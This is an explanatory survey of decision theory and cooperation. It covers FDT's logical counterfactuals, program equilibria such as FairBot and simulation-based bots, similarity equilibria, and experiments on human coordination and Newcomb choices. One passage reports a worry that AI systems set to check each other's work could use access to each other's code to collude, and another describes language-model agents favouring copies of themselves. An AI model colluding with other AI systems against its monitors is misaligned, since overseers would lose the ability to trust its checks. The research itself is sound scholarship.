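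Schwarz raises three difficulties. First, mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction anything follows. By that standard, "if FDT returned 'take both', Box 2 would be empty" and "if FDT returned 'take both', Box 2 would contain a million" are both true. Second, if Rose stays certain of the basic facts of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out, her credences no longer obey the laws of probability. Third, it is unclear what she should keep fixed. When she supposes that FDT returns something different in this problem, she needs to know whether it would still return the same answers in others.

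Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They expect the difficulty to be "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. This comparison helps while Rose doesn't know what her procedure will return, but it helps less once she can work it out, because mathematicians don't go on asking what else would be true if a proved theorem were false.

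Schwarz asks why Rose doesn't instead suppose something possible, such as that she is the kind of agent who defects. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They say she would still have to imagine every predictor of her actual function changing its prediction to match, which raises the original question again.

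In October 2026 a LessWrong contributor argued that the question has no answer. jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, starts with a consistent theory of arithmetic that can prove what any program returns, if the program finishes. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes something false about a program, for instance that it returns "defect" when it really returns "cooperate". The theory can refute that supposition, so adding it produces a contradiction, and ordinary logic cannot then single out what else would have been different. FDT's diagram G is supposed to contain exactly this information. One can draw an arrow from Rose's procedure to Bill's choice by hand, as Yudkowsky and Soares do for Newcomb's being, but jessicata thinks that there are no facts for such a drawing to capture, and that FDT is therefore ill-defined. (In the fable behind the title, the mice agree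 to hang a bell on the cat, but have no way of doing it.)

The argument is against the formula that contains "do". jessicata explicitly sets aside UDT and versions of EDT that condition on logical facts, so a defender of FDT could switch to one of these. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that Rose could condition on what her procedure returns while she is still uncertain about it, but they had no formal definition of the conditional probabilities this would require when the condition is false. The switch would also bring FDT closer to EDT, whose correlations FDT was meant to avoid.

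*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a parable posted a month later, considers a simpler counterfactual about a machine. A delivery robot takes an hour and tells a judge that the route the customer says takes 15 minutes would have taken six hours. The robot is deterministic, so it could not logically have gone the other way, and nobody can check its claim against what happened. In everyday life a map would settle the dispute, because the length of a road doesn't depend on the robot's program. Rose's question is harder because she wants to know which other things depend on hers.

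### A thousand agents and one volunteer

FDT can leave a choice open even with a complete diagram. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that run the same deterministic program and can't communicate. Each cares only about its own payoff and can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, each agent that didn't volunteer gets $1 million, and the volunteers get nothing. If the agents also observe the same things, either they all volunteer and lose $1 each, or none of them volunteer and they get nothing. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend not volunteering.

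Now each agent learns its own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. Under CDT and EDT they still don't volunteer. FDT's advice depends on whether it evaluates acts or policies. loops thinks that a version that evaluates acts would treat agents with different numbers as independent, since their inputs differ, and nobody would volunteer. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a policy for all inputs at once. Before an agent learns its number, a policy with k volunteers is worth

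EU(k) = (1,000 − k)/1,000 × $1,000,000 − k/1,000 × $1

for any k from 1 to 1,000, and nothing if k is 0. One volunteer is best, at just under $999,000. But there are 1,000 policies with one volunteer, one for each serial number, and they are all equally good.

FDT doesn't specify how to choose among the tied options. The agents' shared program breaks the tie, as it did for the two copies who had to choose different letters. If it picks the lowest number, for example, agent 1 will pay its dollar.

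Coordination can fail if the agents break ties differently. Suppose each agent is equally likely to have a rule that picks the lowest-numbered agent or one that picks the highest, independently of the others. Agents 1 and 1,000 then each volunteer half the time, so there is a one in four chance that neither volunteers and everyone gets nothing, even though all the agents follow FDT.

A commenter asked whether a good theory needs to break such ties, since an agent could toss a coin instead. The agents in the example have no source of randomness. If they had one, their best option without using their numbers would be to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%, which is worth roughly $992,000 to each. The shared tie-breaking rule is worth about $7,000 more.

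Agent 1 gains nothing from the rule, because it pays so that the others can get rich. It would have welcomed the arrangement before the numbers were assigned, but once it knows its number it has no selfish reason to adopt FDT. loops compares agent 1's position to that of someone in the counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed the wrong way.

### How similar do two agents have to be?

The tie-breaking example shows that following the same decision theory isn't enough for two agents to share a procedure. Making the same choice isn't enough either. If Bill cooperates with everyone, he and Rose may both cooperate, but he would have cooperated even if her procedure had returned "defect". Their memories and tastes can differ, though, as long as the reasoning that settles this choice is the same. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full statement of FDT needs a notion of similarity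 as well as an account of logical counterfactuals.

MacAskill doubts there is an objective fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator whose answers match ours except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. The two machines compute different things if the sign means the same in both places, but they compute the same thing in different notation if the foreign sign means the opposite. Someone who knows how the displays correspond can still work out one answer from the other, which may be all that Rose needs. But MacAskill adds that if any correspondence will do, part of the US economy might happen to match her procedure, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. Demski thinks the other decision theories face similar indeterminacy. FDT is more exposed to it, however, because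 its advice depends directly on what counts as the same procedure.

MacAskill also points out that a predictor may not model the agent at all. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor can do better than chance by knowing only the chooser's nationality. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, so the agent should take both boxes. He concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was part of its appeal. Neal likewise recommends taking both boxes when the predictor sorts people into categories and one box when it simulates them.

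This objection is weaker if Rose isn't sure how the being works. Let s be her credence that the prediction came from an accurate model of her procedure, and suppose that otherwise it came from something like her nationality. Taking only Box 2 then gains her $1,000,000 × s and costs her $1,000, so FDT recommends it if s is above 0.001. A causalist who suspects that her choice might affect the box gets the same result.

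In the running game, Rose needs a much higher credence. Let s be her credence that Bill's choice comes from the same procedure as hers, and c the probability that he cooperates if it doesn't:

EU(cooperate) = 2s + (1 − s) × 2c

EU(defect) = s + (1 − s) × (2c + 1)

Cooperating is better by 2s − 1, so FDT recommends it if s is above 1/2, whatever c is. EDT uses the match probability instead. Suppose s is 0.4, and Bill's similar upbringing makes him match Rose two thirds of the time even if he runs a different procedure. Her match probability is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, so EDT recommends cooperating. FDT doesn't count the matches that come from their upbringing, so it recommends defecting because s is below 1/2.

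## Can agents that know each other's code or similarity cooperate in equilibrium?

So far, Rose has had a reason to cooperate in the running game only if she accepts EDT or FDT. If Bill's choice can respond to how she decides, she also has a causal reason. Suppose Rose and Bill each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. The program Rose submits now affects what Bill's program does, and that effect counts under CDT. They are playing an ordinary game whose strategies are programs.

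### Programs that recognize their copies

In 1988 J. V. Howard described a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz (2004) built a general theory on this idea in *Program Equilibrium*. He defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a program, so no player can gain by changing only their own program.

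If Rose and Bill both submit Howard's program, the codes match and each gets 2. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program defects and she gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, although mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the running game itself.

Tennenholtz also proved which payoffs program equilibria can produce in any game. They are exactly the payoffs that the players could get by each choosing a strategy, possibly a randomized one, and that give every player at least her threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she replies as well as she can. In the running game it is 1, because Bill can always defect. The programs that produce these payoffs contain the agreed strategies and a punishment for each player. If one player's program differs from the expected text, the other programs carry out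 that player's punishment.

The theorem allows very uneven outcomes. Rose's program might always cooperate while Bill's cooperates only two thirds of the time, which gives her a payoff of 1.33 and him 2.33. She still can't gain by submitting a different program, because she would then get at most 1.

Comparing texts is also fragile. Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that even an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes the original program defect against the new version. Rose could give her program a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

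### Cooperating on proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can get more than 2 by playing against it.

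It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, because each one's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit their code. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955: if the axioms can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then they can prove S.

Let A be the statement that Rose's FairBot cooperates with Bill's, and B the statement that Bill's cooperates with Rose's.

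1. Rose's FairBot cooperates if B has a proof. So if B has a proof, A is true.
2. In the same way, if A has a proof, B is true.
3. Any proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. These steps use only the two programs' code and elementary logic, so the axioms can prove the conclusion of step 3. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove "A and B".
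5. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true". If L has a proof, the axioms can also prove that L has a proof, and therefore prove S. By assumption, S is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, then S is true, which is what L states. This argument is a proof of L, so S follows.

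The result depends on FairBot defecting by default. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects, then by the same argument each proves the other's defection and both defect.

FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. No real program can search through every possible proof, but a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. This is surprising because each program might seem to need a proof that the other has a proof that it has a proof, and so on past any limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a concrete proof system for such programs, with results checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

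FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 where it could have had 3. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits unconditional cooperators. The extra proof needs slightly stronger axioms, because FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only if there is no proof that the defector cooperates. Ruling out such a proof requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which the ordinary axioms can't prove.

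Barasz and colleagues argue that exploiting an agent that always cooperates need not be unkind. Their example is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

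Another worry is that FairBot would cooperate with everyone if arithmetic were inconsistent, because every statement would then have a proof. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a variant that runs a single search for proofs that it should cooperate and proofs that it should defect, and acts on the first it finds. Like FairBot, it cooperates with copies of itself and unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. But if arithmetic were inconsistent, its choice would depend on the order of the search. The author found the program's two conditions by brute force and has no rationale for them. If the program finds neither kind of proof, it runs forever, so the game needs a rule for programs that don't finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) mentions the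 option of counting this as defecting.

### Cooperating by simulation

Rose's program could also run Bill's program to see what it does, and then take the same action. But if Bill's program works the same way, each will run the other without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates without running the other program with a small probability ε, and otherwise does what the other program does against it.

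Suppose ε is 0.05 and both players submit this program. Rose's program will probably run Bill's, which will probably run Rose's, and so on. Each program has a 5% chance of cooperating outright, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so Rose and Bill are certain to cooperate. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

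Rose can't do better by submitting something else. In the running game, a player gets 2 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. If Rose's program cooperates with probability c, Bill's cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95c, so she gets

2(0.05 + 0.95c) + (1 − c) = 1.1 + 0.9c

This is highest when c is 1, where she gets 2. Against an unconditional defector, the generosity of Bill's program reduces his payoff from 1 to 0.95.

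In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider simulation more practical than proof because one can always run a large neural network but may be unable to prove anything useful about it. But Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three players, because each program then has to run two others. With ε at 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the process may never end.

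Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many levels of simulation a program runs. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so they stop sooner. With this change, any achievable outcome that gives every player more than their threat point is an equilibrium if ε is small enough.

Without a shared list, some of these outcomes are impossible. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects at random three quarters of the time. The other two programs can each independently detect this at most three quarters of the time, so they both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages 10.75. Other punishments also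 leave him with more than 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

### When agents know only how alike they are

Agents rarely have full access to each other's code, but they may know that they are similar. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, and Douglas Hofstadter later called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". Howard explained it by comparing the players to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum. By this reasoning, Rose and Bill should cooperate if they are bound to make the same choice.

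The economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium leads to the same choice without requiring a prediction about the other player. A strategy passes his test if no player would prefer everyone to switch to a different one. A causalist can object to both ideas on the grounds that Rose's choice doesn't change Bill's.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this objection by again having the players submit policies. Each policy receives only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. In the paper's simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

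If both thresholds are 1, neither number can exceed 1, and both policies always cooperate. If Rose lowers her threshold to 0.8, the gap becomes 0.2. Her policy then cooperates if the noise is at most 0.6, and Bill's cooperates if it is at most 0.8. She gets 2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2 on average, the same as before, so mutual cooperation is barely an equilibrium in the running game. If Bill's cooperation were worth 3 to her, lowering her threshold would reduce her average payoff from 3 to 2.8. This reasoning works under CDT because Rose's threshold affects the number that Bill's policy receives.

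With a suitable measure of difference, a single number allows the same range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's theorem does for two players, including those with unequal payoffs. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best equilibria of games like this one give both players the same payoff under some natural conditions, such as that the measure treats the players alike and is lowest for copies. If Bill were getting more than Rose, she could gain by submitting a copy of his policy.

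Duclaux and colleagues instead let each program see a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also made cooperation more common in a simulated population where successful programs spread. They worry that AI systems meant to check each other's work might use the same information to collude.

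### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, keep the original game and change the definition of equilibrium. Let b be the probability, from one player's point of view, that the other would make the same switch if she changed her strategy. Otherwise the other keeps to the original strategy. If both players in a symmetric game use strategy s, they are in a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

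U(s, s) ≥ b × U(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × U(s′, s)

Here U(s′, s) is the payoff from using s′ against s. When b is 0, only one player switches, and the condition is that of a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, both switch together, so s must be the strategy with the highest payoff when both use it, as in Kantian equilibrium.

In the running game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2. If Rose switches to defecting, Bill defects too with probability b and otherwise still cooperates, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if

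2 ≥ b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

which means that b is at least 1/2. Mutual defection gives each player 1. If Rose switches to cooperating, Bill joins her with probability b, so mutual defection is an equilibrium if

1 ≥ b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b

which means that b is at most 1/2. Above 1/2, mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium, and below 1/2, mutual defection is.

The same test can rule out one of the two equilibria of the stag hunt. If both hunters hunt stag, neither gains by switching to hare, whatever b is. If both hunt hare, switching to stag is worth 4b, so hunting hare is an equilibrium only if b is at most 3/4.

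### Why the threshold is 1/2 and not 3/4

Under EDT, Rose should cooperate in the running game if her match probability is above 3/4. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and Bill's cooperation raises it by 2, so she should cooperate if doing so raises her credence that he will cooperate by more than 1/2. A match probability of 3/4 gives an increase of exactly 1/2, because her credence that he will cooperate is then 3/4 if she cooperates and 1/4 if she defects.

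With a match probability of p, the difference is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which gives the threshold of 3/4. With a similarity of b, Bill makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise does what he would have done anyway, so the difference is b. Two people who toss separate coins match half the time, so p is 1/2, but b is 0 because neither would follow the other.

The distinction matters if somebody tells Rose only that Bill is "60% similar" to her. If 60% is her match probability, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8. If it is b, and Bill would otherwise defect, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1. (Language models given such figures have interpreted them in both ways.)

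FDT also has a threshold of 1/2 in this game, but it applies only to the chance that Bill's choice comes from the same procedure as Rose's, whereas b can also reflect a similar upbringing. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who sees b as mere correlation will defect however high b is. They offer their concept mainly as a description of how language models choose, so unlike program equilibrium, it doesn't avoid the dispute between EDT and CDT.

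### Gaps and larger groups

Some games have no similarity equilibrium. In an example from Kundu and colleagues, two players choose among three acts that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 2, a loss −2 and a match 1. If both choose the same act, switching to the one that beats it is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × 2 = 2 − b, which is more than 1 unless b is 1. Randomizing doesn't produce an equilibrium either, so none exists for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

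In larger groups, the similarity required depends on how many others have to join in. Suppose each of n players can contribute 1 to a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. With three players, each contribution returns 0.5 to every player. Rose expects 2b of the others to follow her, so contributing is worthwhile if 0.5 × (1 + 2b) > 1, which again requires b > 1/2. With 100 players, b must be above about 0.66.

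The requirement is much stricter if everyone has to take part. If all ten hunters are needed to catch a stag worth 4 to each, and a hare is worth 3, a hunter who switches to stag succeeds only if the other nine follow. Hunting hare therefore remains an equilibrium unless b is above about 0.97.

### Agreeing on a program and trusting the code

Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still a program equilibrium. If Bill submits a program that always defects, Rose can't get more than 1. She still gets 1 if she submits FairBot, since it defects too, so she doesn't face the risk that a lone stag hunter does.

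Agreeing on how to share the gains is harder. Rose might submit a program that punishes Bill's unless his always cooperates while hers defects a third of the time, and Bill might submit the same program with the roles reversed. Both programs then defect. Barasz and colleagues note that in more complicated games, programs like FairBot lead to bargaining problems without resolving them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) explores whether programs could use their access to each other's code to make such failures less harmful.

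Rose also has to know that the code she sees is the code that will run. If Bill can show her FairBot and then run a program that always defects, her program will cooperate and she will get 0. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup.

Similarity is hard to verify too. According to Kundu and colleagues, two AI agents built on language models are exact copies only if they have the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could measure how similar two agents' policies are and tell both agents the result, but Rose and Bill would have to trust the mediator.

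## How do people choose when they do not know what others will do?

People can't directly inspect how others make decisions, and they rarely know how alike they are. Experimenters have studied how people choose under these conditions, first in games where they can only guess what others will do, and then in problems where their own choice may be a clue to what others do.

### Minimum-effort games

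Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a stag hunt with more players and more options. In groups of 14 to 16, each person privately chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars:

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each member gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A member who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 gets only $0.10. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same effort is a Nash equilibrium.

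Suppose people choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 1/2. With one other person, the chance that this person chooses 7 only has to be above 1/2, but with 14 others who choose independently, the chance for each has to be above about 0.95.

Crawford (1997) reports in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that 31% of participants chose an effort of 7 in the first round of a coordination game, and 2% chose 1. Neither payoff dominance, which selects 7, nor risk dominance, which selects 1, predicted most people's first choices. The experimenters announced the lowest effort after each of ten rounds, and the groups' choices fell towards 1, the worst equilibrium. Crawford attributes this decline to participants' uncertainty about each other. While their choices still vary, the lowest of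 15 efforts is well below the average, and everyone adjusts towards it.

*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments, reports that groups quickly converged on 7 when the experimenters removed the cost of effort for a few rounds. Their efforts fell again once the cost returned. Pairs who kept the same partner coordinated on 7, but when people met a new partner every round, their efforts showed little trend.

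The original result rests on only seven independent observations, by the count of Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004), because members of a group influence one another and each group therefore counts as one. Other researchers have since replicated the slide several times, with groups as small as six. But Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, because groups do better when the best equilibrium pays more, when they play for longer or when they can talk. In one stag hunt, where a hare was worth 800 and a shared stag 1,000, two-way communication eliminated the failures.

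Bidding for places in a game can help players coordinate without talking. In a 1993 experiment that Crawford describes, 18 people bid in each round for nine places in a related game, in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort. All eight groups reached the best equilibrium within three to five rounds, whereas all six groups that played without an auction had settled on inefficient equilibria. The price of a place rose so high that only the best equilibrium would cover it, so everyone who bought one had reason to expect high effort from the others.

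Some people also choose more effort than their own expectations justify. Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022), in *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, asked players in a repeated minimum-effort game to predict the lowest effort among the others, and many consistently chose a higher effort than they predicted. In a single round this wastes money, but over many rounds it may encourage the others to raise their efforts.

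### Putting a price on uncertainty about others

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, measured how much money people would accept instead of depending on others. They had 174 people in Frankfurt and Barcelona choose between a safe sum and an option that paid €15 if enough members of their group also chose it, and nothing otherwise. The safe sum rose from €1.50 to €15 in equal steps, and the point at which a person switched to it showed how much they valued the uncertain option. Groups had 4, 7 or 10 members, and the payout required a third, two thirds or all of the others to choose the same option. Each person also made the same series of choices with the group option replaced by a lottery that had a 2/3 chance of paying €15. Participants saw no results until they had made all 40 decisions, one of which then counted for payment.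 Another 86 people, most of them members of the high-IQ society Mensa, took part in Cologne.

Among participants in Frankfurt who switched consistently, 55% valued the game that required a third of the others more highly than the lottery. When the game required all of the others, 76% valued it less than the lottery. People who avoided the lottery also tended to avoid the games. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) later introduced a way to separate a dislike of depending on others from a general dislike of risk, by varying only whether the uncertainty comes from another player.

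Almost all the games had two equilibria, but many outcomes were easy to predict. When the safe sum each person could have had for certain was €7.50 or less, groups that needed a third of the others would succeed at least 95% of the time. When it was €7.50 or more, groups that needed everyone would succeed at most 7% of the time. Between these extremes, location could matter a lot. With a safe sum of €7.50, seven people who needed two thirds of the others had a 13% chance of success in Frankfurt and an 83% chance in Barcelona.

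Most people were too pessimistic when few others had to join and too optimistic when many had to. Their choices were consistent with beliefs about whether the group as a whole would succeed, but not with beliefs about what each member would do. A person who knew how the others behaved would usually have done best with a strategy close to the global-games solution. In the 2009 published version, Heinemann and colleagues concluded that neither pure nor mixed Nash equilibria could describe people's choices.

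### Cooperating only when the other's move is unknown

In a coordination game, doubt about the others is a good reason for caution. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between independent players, it should make no difference, because defecting dominates. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested this in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Their participants played some games without knowing the other player's move and others after learning it. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025), in *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games*, report the cooperation rates, together with those from a 2006 replication by Busemeyer and Matthews:

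| | Move unknown | Other cooperated | Other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| Busemeyer and Matthews | 34% | 16% | 9% |

If people who don't know the other player's move simply weighed the two cases, the first figure in each row would lie between the other two. But a quarter of Shafir and Tversky's participants defected both when they knew the other player had cooperated and when they knew the other player had defected, yet cooperated when they didn't know. Shafir and Tversky saw this as a violation of Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who would choose an act if she knew an event had occurred, and also if she knew it hadn't, should choose it when she doesn't know. They thought people often fail to consider each possibility in turn.

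But the sure-thing principle assumes that the act is not evidence about the event. With a high enough match probability, a follower of EDT cooperates while the other player's move is unknown, because her cooperating is evidence that the other player cooperates too. Once she learns the move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, and she defects. So for someone who thinks the other player is very much like her, EDT recommends the same pattern that Shafir and Tversky regarded as a mistake.

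Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem in which a computer program predicted choices from a database of earlier participants. Twenty-six (65%) took only one box. Since the program couldn't react to choices people hadn't yet made, Shafir and Tversky saw no good reason to leave the other box. They proposed that one-boxers engage in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if they could influence the prediction without really believing that they could. That diagnosis depends on causal decision theory's standard, because an evidentialist has a reason to take one box even without influencing the prediction.

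### Do expectations cause cooperation or follow from it?

In two 1999 experiments by the economist Rachel Croson, reviewed by Busemeyer and colleagues, some players predicted the other's move before choosing their own. In the first experiment, 55% of these players cooperated, compared with 77.5% of those who made no prediction. In the second, which used different payoffs, the rates were 42.5% and 62.5%. Making a prediction gave players no new information about their opponent, so evidential decision theory gives them no obvious reason to choose differently. The drop suggests that some people cooperate because they haven't thought about what the other might do.

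People who cooperated were more likely to predict cooperation. The correlation between prediction and choice was 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second. The first figure implies that about two thirds of cooperators expected the other person to cooperate, compared with about a fifth of defectors. People may return the cooperation they expect, or they may predict what others will do from their own inclination.

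In a 2020 experiment, Tesar varied whether players chose before or after predicting the other player's choice. Among those who chose first, 65% cooperated and 52% predicted cooperation. Among those who predicted first, 42% cooperated and 39% predicted cooperation. People may predict more cooperation after choosing because they infer others' behaviour from their own, or because they are justifying what they have just done. But choices and predictions were less correlated when the choice came first (0.26, against 0.36), which is surprising if the choice is the main source of the expectation.

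Giving people information about others is a better way to test whether expectations cause cooperation. Blanco and colleagues (2014) did this in a game where one player moves first. If the first player defects, both get 10. If she cooperates, the second player can cooperate, for 14 each, or defect, leaving her with 7. She can therefore expect to earn more by cooperating if she thinks the probability that he will cooperate is above 3/7. When the experimenters told first movers nothing about the others, 28% cooperated, compared with 57% when first movers learned how many others had cooperated as second movers.

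Simply asking players for a prediction had almost the same effect, raising cooperation to 55%. On average, they predicted that 51% of second movers would cooperate, which is above the threshold. Predicting increased cooperation here but reduced it in Croson's games, where defecting was the dominant strategy. In both cases, people moved closer to the best reply to what they expected.

### Choosing an act for the news it brings

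Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are merely signs of a good outcome. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. The experimenters told some of them that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that tolerating it for less time was the healthy sign. The students' tolerance tended to change in the direction they had been told was healthy.

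The tickle defence suggests that self-deception explains this result better than careful evidential reasoning does, even though the result looks like EDT at its least attractive. A student who knows that she is keeping her arm in the water to get good news learns about her motive rather than her heart, so EDT gives her no reason to continue. The good news is convincing only if she doesn't admit to herself why she is doing it.

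In the second experiment, students read about an election and said whether they would vote. One group read that the result would depend on how many of each party's supporters turned out, and the other that voters without a party would decide it. A single supporter's vote had the same tiny effect in both cases, but in the first, a supporter's decision to vote was also a sign that like-minded people would vote. More students in the first group said they would vote.

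The design rules out altruism and civic duty as explanations for the difference, since an extra vote would do the same good under both theories. It doesn't show what the students believed about causes. Wikisum's notes on the study, *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, interpret it as showing that people vote because they think this will cause others like them to vote. That belief is false, but it would give someone who held it a reason to vote under CDT, while an evidentialist could vote without it.

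### People and an AI predictor

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people take only one of two boxes when they think an AI has predicted their choice. They ran four studies with 1,305 online participants. In the first two studies, the first box held $1. The second held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Participants didn't know how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions. In the control conditions, a random device determined what was in the second box.

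| Share taking one box | AI | Random device |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 41% | 26% |
| Study 2, no prior interaction | 45% | 15% |
| Study 2, prior interaction | 42% | 15% |

In Study 2, which had 601 participants, those in the interactive AI condition first answered a chatbot's questions about how they made decisions, but this made no significant difference. They already knew the rules by then, so even a follower of causal decision theory could have tried to seem like someone who would take one box. Neal warns that a proper Newcomb problem must give people ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since thinking earlier might influence the prediction.

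With these payoffs, EDT recommends taking one box only if the AI's accuracy is above 2/3. Participants in Study 2 estimated it at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, taking one box is worth $1.86 (0.62 × $3) and taking both is worth $2.14 ($1 + 0.38 × $3), so EDT also recommends taking both. One-boxers didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than two-boxers did, although they should have if participants were following EDT.

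Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also have more "internal coherence", meaning that they expect to do what they anticipate doing. Their model of evidential reasoning fits the choices better than their causal one, and a mixture of the two fits slightly better still. However, they inferred coherence from the choices instead of measuring it separately. Kment's theory implies that belief in determinism should favour one-boxing, but the two were not associated. Some one-boxers wrote that they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI expected, which would earn them nothing if the AI expected them to take both boxes.

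The same effect appears with human predictors. In a third study, with 303 people, Naito and Shirado used everyday stories, such as one about a company that makes job offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. People gave up the extra option in 37% of cases when a human expert made the prediction, 27% when an AI did and 11% when there was no prediction.

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took one got nothing. In the final round, 31% still took one box.

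### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation of cooperating and one-boxing, in its simplest form, predicts different results:

| | Learning that the other cooperated | Predicting the other's move first | Having a more accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential reasoning** | cooperation stops | little change | one-boxing rises at a threshold |
| **Wishful thinking** | cooperation falls | unclear | no particular threshold |
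| **Altruism** | cooperation continues | little change | no effect |
| **Not considering each case** | cooperation falls | cooperation falls | no effect |

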